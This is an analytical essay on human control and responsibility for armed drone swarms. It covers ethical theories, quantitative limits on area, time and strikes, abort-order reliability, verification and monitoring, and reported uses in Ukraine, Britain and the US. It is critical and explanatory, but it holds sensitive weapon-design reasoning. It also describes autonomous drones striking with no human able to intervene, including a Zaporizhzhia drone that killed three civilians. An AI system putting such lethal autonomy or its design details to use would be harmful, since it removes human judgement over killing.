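Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can control a weapon from far away and long beforehand, but they doubt that following an official targeting procedure guarantees such control. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to assess before using an autonomous weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, how much supervision it needs, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether an enemy could take it over. Commanders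 may be unable to assess all this even when a procedure requires them to.

The wider process is therefore a good place to look for responsible people, but holding only "the organisation" responsible is a poor answer. Before launch, a reviewer could ask for the names of the people who approved the target description, accepted the error rate and decided how many drones one operator could supervise.

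### Spread too thin, then blamed on one person

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh doubts that naming individuals can adequately account for what a swarm does. Most writing on the ethics of military robots is about a lone killer machine, and most theories of responsibility assume a person who fully controls an action. In a swarm, the action emerges from many machines and people, and no single one controls it. Coeckelbergh therefore suggests judging the behaviour of the whole network and developing a new theory that spreads responsibility across it. The development of military robots is also spread out, since civilian universities and companies supply much of the software and many of the parts.

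Coeckelbergh's argument works well against trying to find one person who "did" a particular strike. It does much less to excuse the people who built and launched the swarm, because launching it was an ordinary action that somebody could have refused to take. Coeckelbergh also accepts that people can control a swarm centrally. Giving the drones a share of the responsibility brings back Sparrow's problem, because a drone cannot suffer punishment or explain itself to a grieving family.

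Verbruggen raises two ethical worries about swarms. The first, drawn from Coeckelbergh, is that using many networked machines at once may weaken people's sense of responsibility for the result. The second is that operators will take the blame for missions they struggled to control. Both problems can easily arise in the same mission. For example, the testers might assume that the commander will keep the drones away from farms, while the commander assumes that the operator will catch any errors and the operator assumes that the testers have made the software reliable. If the drones then strike the wrong target, investigators may blame the operator because the operator's name is in the log.

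The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human in a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and its builders. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* describes the operator as a "latecomer", who can influence a weapon only as far as its design allows.

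In *Human control of AI systems*, Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) give two examples from outside war, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of an airliner flying from Rio to Paris. In both, the operators could not work out why their systems had failed or correct the problem. The researchers add that organisations often respond to such failures with more automation, which leaves people with less practice and less awareness the next time. They also warn that operators who trust a system too much may shirk part of their responsibility for decisions, so an operator put in an unfair position can still be partly at fault.

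One way to judge whether blaming the operator is fair is to ask what the operator could have known and done in time. In the time budget for the 24 drones, one operator could not check every flagged vehicle. If the drones wrongly struck an unchecked vehicle, responsibility would fall on whoever sent so many drones with a single operator and let them attack unchecked targets. If the operator saw children in a clear picture and ordered the strike anyway, the operator would bear most of the blame.

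Operators also have some duty to check their systems beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a pilot should check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible. An operator who finds in training that the pictures arrive too late should therefore say so. This demand is fair only if the operator can refuse the mission without being punished.

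### Human dignity against accuracy

Some critics would object to a swarm that selected human targets even if it never made a mistake and everyone knew who was responsible, because they believe that letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity. The Holy See is among those who consider this wrong in principle. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow concludes that the case for autonomous weapons being evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to justify a ban.

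One difficulty for this view is that artillery kills soldiers whom no gunner has seen. Defenders of the view can reply that the gunner at least chose where and when to fire, while the commander of a swarm that hunts soldiers leaves the choice of victims to software. This reply distinguishes swarms from artillery but not from mines, which Sparrow also condemns. Another difficulty is that a swarm that attacks only tanks does not select people as targets but will still kill the crews, who may have the same complaint as soldiers on foot.

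By contrast, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that using robots is justified if they would cause fewer deaths than human soldiers. Critics such as Sharkey doubt that robots would be safer. If they were, however, a ban would result in more deaths, and anyone defending it on grounds of dignity would have to explain why the way targets are selected matters more than the lives of the civilians who would otherwise have survived.

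Simpson and Müller also defend autonomous weapons, but they think counting deaths is not enough. In their example, each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, which leaves 20 expected deaths. Another cuts the risk to 19 million people to 1 in 19 million but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. The second policy leaves only 11 expected deaths, but it benefits the 19 million by making the other million five times as likely to die as before.

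They therefore set two conditions for autonomous weapons. The weapons must pose less risk to civilians on the enemy's side than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. A swarm that reduced deaths across a district by concentrating its strikes near one village would probably fail the first condition, because the villagers would be worse off. Swarm B would fail the second, even if it were safer than human soldiers, if the same drones would endanger fewer civilians with an operator choosing each target.

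These conditions protect civilians. Simpson and Müller assume that combatants have no complaint about being killed, but the dignity objection also applies to enemy soldiers. Accuracy tests can therefore show whether a swarm meets these conditions, but they cannot resolve the dignity objection.

### Which swarms each position rejects

Each position implies a threshold, and swarm B could fall short of all of them near a village.

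| Position | Threshold | Why swarm B might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking and tracing | The swarm responds to the relevant reasons, and one person understands it and accepts having to answer for it | It mistakes farm trucks for army trucks, or its commander overrates the software |
| Responsibility gap | Someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes | Nobody decided which drivers would die |
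| Tolerance level | Civilians face less risk than from human forces, and as little as is feasible | An operator choosing each target would be safer |
| Distributed control | The organisation controls every critical targeting decision | Nobody in it judges targets found during the mission |
| Two tiers | Planning limits the mission, and the design responds to the planners' reasons | The drones meet situations outside the plan |
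| Fair blame | Whoever would take the blame could have prevented the harm | The operator cannot check targets in time |
| Dignity | A person decides to kill each human target | The drones choose vehicles, and so the people in them |

The last entry depends on whether attacking a crewed vehicle counts as selecting people.

Different reasons call for different remedies. If engineers made swarm B's software so accurate that adding an operator would no longer make civilians safer, that could satisfy Simpson and Müller, but it would not help a commander who still misunderstands the swarm. Training the commander could satisfy the tracing condition. The operator might still be in a moral crumple zone, which the armed force could fix by sending fewer drones or by stating in advance that the operator is not responsible for strikes nobody could check. None of these changes would answer the dignity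 objection, because the drones would still select whom to kill.

Swarm A, in which the operator chooses every target, can also fail. An operator with 20 seconds per vehicle and one blurred picture still formally makes every decision to kill. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that the operator's presence is not enough for control, while Verbruggen would worry that the operator will take the blame. Simpson and Müller might still accept the arrangement if it endangered civilians less than any feasible alternative.

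The positions conflict most sharply over a swarm that hunts soldiers in open country, is highly accurate, and has a commander who understands it thoroughly. Simpson and Müller could permit it, and so could Umbrello. Someone who believes that a person must decide on each killing would reject it, however well it performed.

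## Setting limits before launch and testing that they hold

The draft treaty rules require people to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects, and Simpson and Müller want the risk to civilians to be as low as feasible. To test a swarm against either requirement, engineers must first turn it into a specific condition, such as "no drone strikes more than 30 minutes after launch", which they can check against the flight log.

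A commander can turn a duty into a testable condition by asking how the duty might fail. For example, the duty to verify targets fails if the operator's picture is out of date, so the commander must set a maximum age for the picture, such as 20 seconds. A strike based on a 21-second-old picture then breaks the condition, whatever the drone hits.

The December 2025 draft from the CCW GGE on LAWS calls for restrictions on the types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. These are most of the relevant quantities, but the draft gives no numbers for them. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, proposes controls on the weapon's parameters, the environment of use and human supervision. These controls can partly substitute for one another. For example, if an operator can watch the swarm only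 some of the time, the commander can choose a smaller or emptier area to compensate.

### Limits on targets, place, time and numbers

A short list of target types protects people whose vehicles look like targets. Each type added to the list puts more look-alikes at risk, and in a farming district far more vehicles resemble military trucks than tanks. However, the drones ignore every target that isn't on the list. The list should also stay fixed during the mission. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) calls for a ban on systems that could change the conditions under which they apply force. Reviewers can look for such changes by comparing each drone's target file before and after a flight. But an enemy who welds cages onto tanks may defeat a fixed list until engineers write a new one.

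In the 24-drone example, the boundary is a rectangle of 2 km by 3 km. It protects people outside, but a charge that explodes just inside the line can still injure someone beyond it. If the commander wants every explosion to be at least 100 m inside the line, the drones may strike only within an inner rectangle of 1.8 km by 2.8 km, which rules out strikes in 16 per cent of the area.

A boundary also works only while each drone can determine its position accurately, and an enemy can jam or fake satellite signals. *SwarmNxt* (2026), an open-source platform for research drones, has a safety program that lands any drone that leaves its permitted zone or whose position becomes too uncertain. An armed swarm needs a similar check but perhaps a different response, because landing a drone could leave an explosive charge on the ground.

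The ICRC (2022) wants limits on duration and area partly so that people can exercise judgement about a specific attack. The safe duration depends on the place. The Harpy searches for up to two hours, but van Diggelen and colleagues note that it is not meant for highly unpredictable environments such as cities. Two 15-minute flights would let the commander reassess between them, but would require new batteries and a second trip past the enemy's guns.

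A cap on strikes reduces the harm when the other limits fail. Each of the 24 drones carries one charge, so the swarm can make 24 strikes even if the commander expects only five targets. A cap of five is hard to enforce in a leaderless swarm, because two drones that miss each other's messages may both make the fifth strike. Loading charges onto only five drones removes the need to count. But the nearest armed drone could then be in the opposite corner, 3.6 km from the target, and take six minutes to arrive at 10 m/s.

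Requiring an operator to approve each strike protects against mistakes the software makes with high confidence. It takes between 40 seconds and two minutes of the operator's attention per vehicle, based on the figures in the time budget.

### After a lost link

The commander also has to decide what the drones do when they lose contact. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for a search-and-rescue swarm. If the swarm loses its link to the ground, the drones replan among themselves and carry on. If a drone loses its link to the other drones, it returns to base. Each drone flies home at its own altitude to prevent collisions when many return at once.

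Those rules suit a search, but an armed swarm needs a separate rule for using force. Without the operator, the drones could keep searching, but their permission to strike would lapse.

| Response to a lost link | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hover and wait | Abandoning the mission over a brief dropout | Battery power, and the drone is an easy target |
| Return to base | Leaving explosives among civilians | The enemy may follow the drones home |
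| Land and disarm | A drone wandering out of the area | Somebody may find the charge |
| Search without striking | Losing the information the swarm could gather | Targets escape |
| Continue striking | An enemy stopping the attack by jamming | Nobody can call off a mistake |

The commander must also define how long a link must be down before it counts as lost. If the limit is only one second, ordinary interference will keep interrupting the mission, but with a limit of one minute the drones may strike for that long without supervision.

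### How often a person has to look again

Civilians can drive into the area after launch, even if the mission is limited to 30 minutes. A car travelling at 30 km/h can reach the area from 1 km away in two minutes, and from 15 km away in 30 minutes. For a single check before launch to cover a full 30-minute mission over 6 km², the commander would have to know that there was no car within 15 km of the boundary, which means checking about 860 km².

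Someone therefore has to confirm the situation during the mission. Suppose the operator sees that there are no civilians in the area or within a distance *d* of it, and that civilians outside travel no faster than *v*. The area stays clear for at least *d*/*v* after the camera takes the picture. Some of that time goes on delay. In the earlier example, a minute passed between the picture and the explosion. If *L* is this total delay, the longest safe interval between confirmations is

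*T* = *d*/*v* − *L*.

The table applies this to four situations, with *L* set to one minute. In the farmhouse row, *d* is the distance from the house to a target beside it.

| Situation | Time before a civilian could arrive | Longest interval | Confirmations in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open road, car at 30 km/h, 1 km away | 2 minutes | 1 minute | 30 |
| Open road, car at 60 km/h, 1 km away | 1 minute | None | Not possible |
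| Closed military site, person walking at 5 km/h, 1 km away | 12 minutes | 11 minutes | 3 |
| Farmhouse, person walking at 5 km/h, 50 m away | 36 seconds | None | Not possible |

Even on the slower road, one operator could not keep up. Thirty confirmations at 40 seconds each take 20 minutes, which leaves time to check only 15 of the 72 flagged vehicles. Watching the road out to 2 km would extend the interval between confirmations to three minutes and reduce their number to ten. With swarm A, the operator would need to check the surroundings only just before ordering each strike, so five strikes would take five checks. Swarm B needs regular confirmations because its drones may strike at any moment.

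The figure for the closed site holds only if the gate stays shut. If guards let in a delivery van, it can reach a target as quickly as a car on the open road. The formula also covers only people who arrive, so no confirmation interval protects civilian cooks and mechanics who may already be inside.

Even if the operator has confirmed that nobody is near a target beside the farmhouse, a person could reach it before the explosion. The commander has to exclude the area around the house, or have someone who can call off the strike watch the target until impact.

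### What an average error rate hides

If one flag in 20 is wrong, the 72 flags in a mission contain an average of 3.6 errors. If operators catch four in five of these errors, they miss an average of 0.72 per mission. This assumes there are enough operators to check every flag.

Even when the average is below one, at least one uncaught error can be more likely than not. If errors are independent and each flag has a 1 per cent chance of being an error that nobody catches, the chance of at least one in 72 flags is about 52 per cent. A cap on strikes lowers the average number of wrong targets hit. If people accept all the correct flags, about one accepted flag in 96 is wrong, so 24 strikes would hit 0.25 wrong targets on average, and five strikes would hit 0.05.

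Errors in a swarm are unlikely to be independent, because the drones usually run the same software. Suppose that 19 missions in 20 have no errors and that every flag is wrong in the other, perhaps because the district's farmers all use a trailer that looks like a rocket launcher from above. The average is still 3.6 errors per mission, of which 0.72 get through if people catch four in five. But all the harm occurs in one mission in 20, when about 14 errors get through. People would probably catch fewer than four in five in that mission, since anyone who mistakes the first trailer for a launcher is likely to make the same mistake with the next.

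Requiring several drones to agree may not help either. If three drones are each wrong one time in 20 and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about the same vehicle one time in 8,000, but if the same fault causes their errors, all three will be wrong one time in 20.

Developers often run the same software on every unit in a swarm, for good reasons. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) flew eight drones with identical hardware and the same collision-avoidance program. This let them test one version thoroughly before installing it everywhere, but any flaw in that version would have been on all eight drones. The drones still performed differently in one flight, when two had much longer maximum message delays than the other six. The researchers did not investigate why.

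A commander can reduce errors that the robots share by using a second kind of sensor, such as a thermal camera, or by having different software check each identification. Both add cost and give engineers more to test. A simpler precaution is to suspend all strikes on a type of target once the operator has rejected two flags of that type. Because the robots can share errors, the commander should also look at the worst test mission as well as the average.

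### Why tests of single units are not enough

Suppose each drone can be in only ten states, such as searching, turning or returning with a low battery. Twenty-four drones then have 10²⁴ possible combinations of states. A computer that checked a billion combinations a second would need about 32 million years to check them all. Real drones also have positions and speeds, which make the number far larger. Verbruggen's sources call this the "state space explosion".

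Many swarms also have no derivation for a reviewer to check. According to Verbruggen, programmers typically make small changes to the rules from one experiment to the next until the group does what they want. The result may work well without anyone knowing exactly why, or at what point it would stop working.

Because the units' programs include deliberate randomness, one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed. If a fault appears in one run in 100, testers need about 300 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. They may then struggle to reproduce it, since the same starting positions can produce a different result.

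Each drone also acts on partial information. If two drones strike the same truck because neither received the other's message, both may have followed their rules, and testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem. An enemy's swarm would add interactions that tests of the commander's own drones could not include.

Some limits hold for the whole swarm if they hold for each drone. If no drone can strike without the operator's order, neither can the swarm, however its drones interact. The same goes for the boundary and the time limit. But whether a limit on how many drones strike one truck or gather over one farm holds depends on what the drones do together. Designers should therefore turn group limits into unit limits where they can, for example by loading only five charges instead of programming 24 drones to stop after five strikes in total.

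### Proofs, simulations, flights, monitors and logs

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a design has a certain property, starting from a precise description of the design. *Towards a Formal Specification for Self-organized Shape Formation in Swarm Robotics* (2025) specifies the behaviour of a shape-forming swarm in Z, a notation based on sets and logic. A specification removes ambiguity but doesn't show that any robot obeys it. Model checking goes further by using software to explore the states that a model of the system can reach. *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025) applies it to several robots running ROS2, a widely used robot software framework.

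Mathematical proof works best on small, critical parts of a swarm, such as the code that releases a weapon. Engineers may be able to prove that this code never acts without a valid order. They cannot prove in the same way that a truck is military, because that would need a mathematical description of every truck and every use of one. A proof also covers only the model of the swarm, so if the model leaves out lost messages, the proof does not apply to a swarm that loses them.

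Simulation lets engineers run thousands of missions cheaply. Phillips and colleagues ran the same program on simulated and real drones, and used the simulator to choose how far ahead the drones should look for collisions. But their simulator delivered every message and did not model realistic delays. Outdoors, each drone received on average only about 60 per cent of the messages it should have, and messages typically took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds to arrive. The sensible next step would be to add the measured losses to the simulator and rerun the missions.

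Few researchers get as far as taking such measurements. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 swarm papers from recent robotics and control conferences and found that only 8 per cent included any outdoor experiments, and only 1 per cent included outdoor flights with more than three drones.

The researchers' own field trials consisted of 140 flights by individual drones, including six flights by the whole swarm of eight. From the ground, the researchers ordered the drones to fly to a single point, which would have made them collide. The drones detected all 140 impending collisions, on average 3.2 seconds ahead, and braked in time.

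That is a strong result for a research swarm, but with 140 successes the failure rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Some faults appear only when the whole swarm flies, and with only six trials of that kind, their rate could be as high as 39 per cent. The drones also flew over 7,800 m², while the 24-drone example covers an area nearly 800 times as large. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli add that military tests must allow for what an adversary might do, and nobody was trying to jam these drones.

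A run-time monitor checks a swarm while it flies. In the same experiments, each drone calculated all the positions it could reach in the next four seconds and sent the result to the others, repeating this twice a second. If two drones' possible positions overlapped, they braked and hovered until the ground station gave the all-clear. This avoids having to test every combination in advance, because the drones check only the situation they are in.

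The monitor has to be reliable. Giacomossi and colleagues would put it on separate hardware, so that a crash in the swarm software could not disable it. They assume that a flight computer fails once in 10,000 hours and want fewer than one uncontrolled crash in 10 million hours. By their calculation, the monitor must then catch more than 99.91 per cent of critical faults. To demonstrate that at 95 per cent confidence, testers would have to inject about 3,300 faults, and the monitor would have to catch every one. This is a design study, and they leave flight tests for later.

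Monitors are good at enforcing limits on things a drone can measure, such as speed, position and time, but much less useful for deciding whether a strike is justified. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (2025) combines a fixed safety envelope with a rule that people are consulted about actions flagged as uncertain, costly or ethically complex. Operators can also inspect the reasons for a decision. But if software does the flagging, a person may never see an action that the software is wrongly confident about. In an armed swarm, a person should be consulted about every strike, however confident the software is.

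Logs let investigators find out afterwards which limits held. Phillips and colleagues collected each drone's logs, reconstructed what one drone had received over about ten seconds, and matched it with video from the ground. An armed drone usually destroys its own log when it strikes, so it should first send the key facts, including the picture, the order, the time and the software version, to the operator or another drone. Sending them uses bandwidth, and an enemy who captures a drone may be able to read its log. The drones' clocks must also agree, or investigators may be unable to tell whether a strike came before or after an order to stop.

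### When an abort order does not reach every drone

Phillips and colleagues' 60 per cent figure comes from messages between drones, and a separate radio handled contact with the ground. But it gives a reasonable idea of what might happen if an abort order were sent over a poor link. If each of 24 drones has a 60 per cent chance of receiving a single order, about ten of them will miss it on average. The chance that all 24 receive it is about one in 200,000.

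Repeating the order helps a great deal.

| Times sent | Chance that a particular drone misses every one | Chance that at least one of 24 does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 1% | 22% |
| 9 | 0.03% | 0.6% |

Sending nine orders at two a second takes four seconds. These figures hold only if losses are independent, which is optimistic. A drone behind a hill may miss all nine orders, and so may every drone near a jammer.

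The operator may not know which drones have stopped. If each drone acknowledges the order over an equally poor link, only 36 per cent will both receive a single order and get a reply through to the operator. The operator would see about nine acknowledgements and could not tell which of the other 15 drones had stopped and which were still attacking.

Message delays can also make an abort order fail. In the second phase of Phillips and colleagues' trials, the slowest message took 2.8 seconds. A drone closing on a target at 10 m/s covers 28 m in that time and, with the braking rate used earlier, needs another 5 m to stop. An abort order sent when the drone is less than 33 m from the target could therefore come too late. An earlier order to attack could also arrive after the abort and restart the attack. Numbering the orders prevents this by letting the drones ignore any older than the latest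 abort.

A safer design makes permission to strike expire. Suppose the ground station renews the permission twice a second, and each drone may strike only if it has received a renewal in the last ten seconds. To stop the attack, the operator sends an abort order and ends the renewals. Even a drone that misses every abort order then loses its permission within ten seconds. Random message losses would rarely interrupt a legitimate attack, since a drone would have to miss 20 renewals in a row. The ground station should also stop renewing permission when the operator's last confirmation of the situation goes out of date.

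The drawback is that a jammer can stop the swarm from attacking. Engineers of civilian systems accept similar drawbacks. The ICRC (2019) points out that standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars have strict requirements for human intervention and deactivation, or for a fail-safe. The December 2025 draft would allow a mechanism such as self-destruction instead of timely deactivation, but the ICRC (2026) asks for effective human supervision, timely intervention and deactivation. A 30-minute self-destruct timer would not let people intervene in time, because a mistake in minute 3 could continue for another 27 minutes.

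### A checklist before launch

The evidence should come from the swarm that will fly, at its full size and with its current software.

| What to check | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| The drones strike only listed targets | Test results on look-alikes from the same district and season, and target files that match before and after flight |
| They stay within the area and time | Flight logs from trials in which testers faked satellite signals and let the time run out |
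| They stay within the cap on strikes | A record of the charges loaded, and simulations with measured message losses showing the most strikes on one target |
| A person approves each strike | A proof or fault test of the weapon-release code, and a timed trial of the operator at the expected rate of flags |
| Confirmations are frequent enough | The measured delay, a map of nearby roads and houses, and the resulting interval |
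| Shared errors are tolerable | The number of wrong targets in the worst test mission, and results from an independent sensor or program |
| The group behaves as expected | The number of full-swarm trials, the failures, and the highest failure rate that those results leave possible |
| The drones respond safely to a lost link | Logs from flights in which testers cut the link during a search and during an attack |
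| An abort stops every drone | The time until the last drone stopped, measured at full range and under jamming |
| Investigators can reconstruct a strike | A complete record of a test strike, recovered without the drone that made it |

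## Judging real swarms: Ukraine, military trials and civil drones

Outsiders rarely get the flight logs and test results needed to check a swarm properly, and usually have only press reports, company announcements and official statements. From these they can still try to work out who chose the area, who chose the target, who could stop the attack and whether the drones coordinated with one another. The source of each answer matters, because a manufacturer may exaggerate what its drones can do alone and an army may exaggerate how closely people supervise them.

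### The attack near Bakhmut

In June 2026, New Scientist published an interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, about a battlefield test roughly two years earlier. According to SOFX's summary of his account, *Ukraine's AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control*, ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a designated area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which onboard AI found and attacked targets. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that nobody had a link to the drones or could see their video. Human-piloted drones later surveyed the area, and the reported toll was "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

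Many outlets have repeated the story, but it comes from one man, Kokhanovskyy, who sells drones. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and officially prohibits using AI in the final stage of an interception. The test he described would break that policy, which is some reason to believe him, although the publicity may also help his company. The details don't quite fit together. Small Wars Journal dates the test to around mid-2024 and SOFX places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but in mid-2024 Russia was attacking around Chasiv Yar.

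The later survey could show that people had died, but not which drone killed them or how its software had classified them. It also does not account for most of the ten drones. Some may have missed, found nothing, struck the same target as another drone or hit something that the survey did not record.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz and Small Wars Journal both call the ten drones a swarm, but neither describes one drone responding to another. Even with the link to the operator cut, the drones could have exchanged messages or reacted to their neighbours. If a drone skipped the truck because another had already attacked it, the ten were coordinating. If each drone did exactly what it would have done alone, the Ukrainians launched ten autonomous weapons together, which Verbruggen would call a proto-swarm. Without evidence of coordination, "proto-swarm" is the safer description. The difference affects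 testing, because trials of a single drone reveal much less about a swarm than about ten independent drones.

In either case, people chose the area, software chose the targets and nobody could stop the attack. Choosing the area can be enough control if the person who chooses it has good grounds to expect that everything the drones might attack there is a lawful target and will remain one until the attack ends. Kokhanovskyy's remark that "Everything it sees will be killed" suggests that the boundary was the main thing separating lawful targets from everyone else.

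A boundary is poorly suited to that job on a front line. Few civilians may remain there, but the law also protects soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. The situation could also change while the drone is in flight. If "several kilometres" means five, a drone flying at 10 m/s takes more than eight minutes to arrive, and someone on foot could walk nearly 700 m into the area in that time.

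The commander may have watched the area until launch and had strong evidence about who was there. Without such evidence, choosing the area was not enough. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says the drones had instructions to destroy everything they encountered. If so, better recognition software would not have solved the problem, because the drones had no instructions to spare anyone.

The evidence is firmer for a Russian attack in July 2026. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes a single drone that its operators had programmed to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. It failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three. Forensic analysis found that it was flying without a link to an operator and steering itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip.

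This case involved a single drone rather than a swarm, but it shows a danger that choosing the target in advance cannot remove. The operators had selected a much narrower target than "everything" in an area, yet the drone killed people somewhere else. The immediate cause seems to have been its flight path, not the choice of target. A pilot with live video might have steered around the building or called off the attack.

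### Small armed groups in regular Ukrainian use

Ukrainian units also use software from the Ukrainian start-up Swarmer that leaves people a larger role. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones* describes a typical mission with three drones: one reconnaissance drone and two bombers, each of which may carry up to 25 small bombs. The operator sets the zone where the drones look for enemy positions, orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video, and can abort the mission. The drones work out when each bomber acts.

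Press accounts give different impressions of this arrangement. The Decoder, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, writes that the drones decide which of them will attack and when, "operating without ongoing human intervention". Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports Swarmer's statement that humans approve strikes. Both can be true, because a person can order a strike and leave the drones to decide which of them carries it out, as with swarm A in the 24-drone example.

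The value of the operator's approval depends partly on who marks the targets in the video. If software marks several and the operator chooses among them, this is Sharkey's level 2. If software marks one for the operator to approve, it is level 3, which Sharkey rejects. The value of the approval also depends on how much a single order covers. Two fully loaded bombers carry 50 bombs in total, so an order to engage could mean one bomb on one dugout or dozens along a trench. An investigator should ask to see the order itself, not just confirm that somebody gave one.

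The drones do appear to coordinate. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports that Serhii Kupriienko, Swarmer's founder, defines a swarm as a group in which every drone has full information about the others and can make decisions independently, without a leader. This definition is narrow, and many designs that researchers call swarms would not meet it. But a scout and two bombers have distinct roles, so some roboticists would call them a team rather than a swarm.

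It is harder to establish how often Ukrainian forces use such groups. Kupriienko told Defense One (2025) that front-line users had conducted more than 70,000 operations with the company's software, and Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives a figure of over 100,000 missions since April 2024. Both figures count uses of the software, which also works with a single drone. Analysts cited by Straight Arrow News call Ukraine's use of swarming the first known routine use in combat. But *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, states that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields.

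Part of that disagreement is about what "swarm" means. RUSI uses the term for groups of collectively intelligent drones that react to new situations by themselves, which is a higher standard than two bomber drones coordinating which goes first. The evidence supports regular use of small groups with some coordination, but not large swarms roaming the front.

It also does not show that one person can control many armed drones. Defense One reports that the software reduced the crew for a mission from nine people to three: a navigator, a mission planner and a drone operator. For a typical group of three drones, that is still one person per drone. Swarmer has tested groups of up to 25, was preparing for a test of 100 and designed the software for as many as 690. With the same crew, that would be about 8, 33 and 230 drones per person. Straight Arrow News reports that even the early missions overloaded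 the drones' networks.

The statements from 2019 and 2020 that military swarms were not yet operational are therefore out of date for small groups, because drones that divide up an attack among themselves have gone from research programmes to use in a war. The statements still seem about right for armed swarms of dozens or hundreds of drones, because those larger numbers come from tests and design targets.

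Mass attacks can make swarms look more common than they are. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls "swarm" one of the most overused words of the war, because people routinely apply it to large Russian attacks with Shahed drones. Colonel Pavlenko, a Ukrainian officer interviewed by Janes, says that waves of such drones are combined with ballistic missiles in an attack at least once a week. Some of the weapons carry radios that form a mesh network, which passes messages from one weapon to the next. Pavlenko still distinguishes these attacks from a swarm. A radio link between drones does not prove coordination, because a mesh network can extend the range of a human pilot's commands without the drones deciding anything together.

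Ukraine also uses group control to carry supplies. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes cargo drones that take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator marks an area on a map, and the system calculates collision-free routes for the whole group. All the drones appear in one interface, and the operator takes manual control of each only in the final minutes of its flight.

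If one system plans every route and the drones only follow them, this is not a swarm in the strict sense. The division of work is still sensible, because a person takes over where a mistake is most likely to matter. The manual stage also limits the size of the group. If each delivery needs three minutes of piloting, one operator can complete at most 20 an hour, however many drones are in the air, and the drones have to arrive at least three minutes apart. The ministry credits the technology with helping one battalion, the Da Vinci Wolves, to double its deliveries within a month. That is encouraging, but better weather, more drones or a quieter front could also have contributed to the increase.

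### British and American trials

British companies have tested a larger armed group. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026), drawing on a report in The Telegraph, describes eight quadcopters flying in Wales. Two scouted ahead while the others tracked targets. The drones picked the targets themselves, and a human gave permission to strike.

That human role matches Sharkey's level 3, and the person may have given approval without exercising judgement. The companies developed the swarm in four months, which left little time for testing. A trial in Wales cannot show how often the software would confuse military vehicles with farm machinery in eastern Europe.

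Two official accounts of another trial differ in how autonomous they make the drones sound. In the Army Warfighting Experiment 2026, Australian, American and British soldiers flew drone swarms over Salisbury Plain. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes the drones "autonomously picking out targets among woodlands". The British Army's *Strength in swarms* emphasises that people must remain responsible for what happens, even when machines make decisions and communicate with each other.

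These statements are compatible, because picking out a target can mean detecting it, and somebody can be responsible for a decision that a machine made. But neither establishes who would decide on an attack. In the British account, a drone pilot calls supplying the system with images of battlefield items a "mammoth task". The recognition software was evidently still being developed, so the trial is better evidence of how three armies shared information than of whether the drones would identify the right targets.

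The human role in using force was clearer in an American live-fire test. The drone software company Auterion reports in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* that one operator assigned objectives to three drones and authorised their strikes. The drones then flew themselves to three separate targets and hit them with charges designed to pierce heavy armour.

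According to Auterion, a person decided whether to attack and the drones flew themselves. That is close to swarm A, but the test may not have involved a swarm, since three drones can hit three assigned targets without communicating, as long as their flight paths don't conflict. Auterion's chief executive concluded that "the one-pilot, one-drone model is obsolete". The test supports that conclusion for flying but provides little evidence about how many targets one person can judge.

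### The Swedish test

In September 2026, the technology site TechRadar reported that a Swedish drone had chosen its own target and bombed it. According to the headline of Amir (2026), *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, the drone relied on a map drawn by humans. The test took place in January, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* ("Without human involvement...", 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the TechRadar article.

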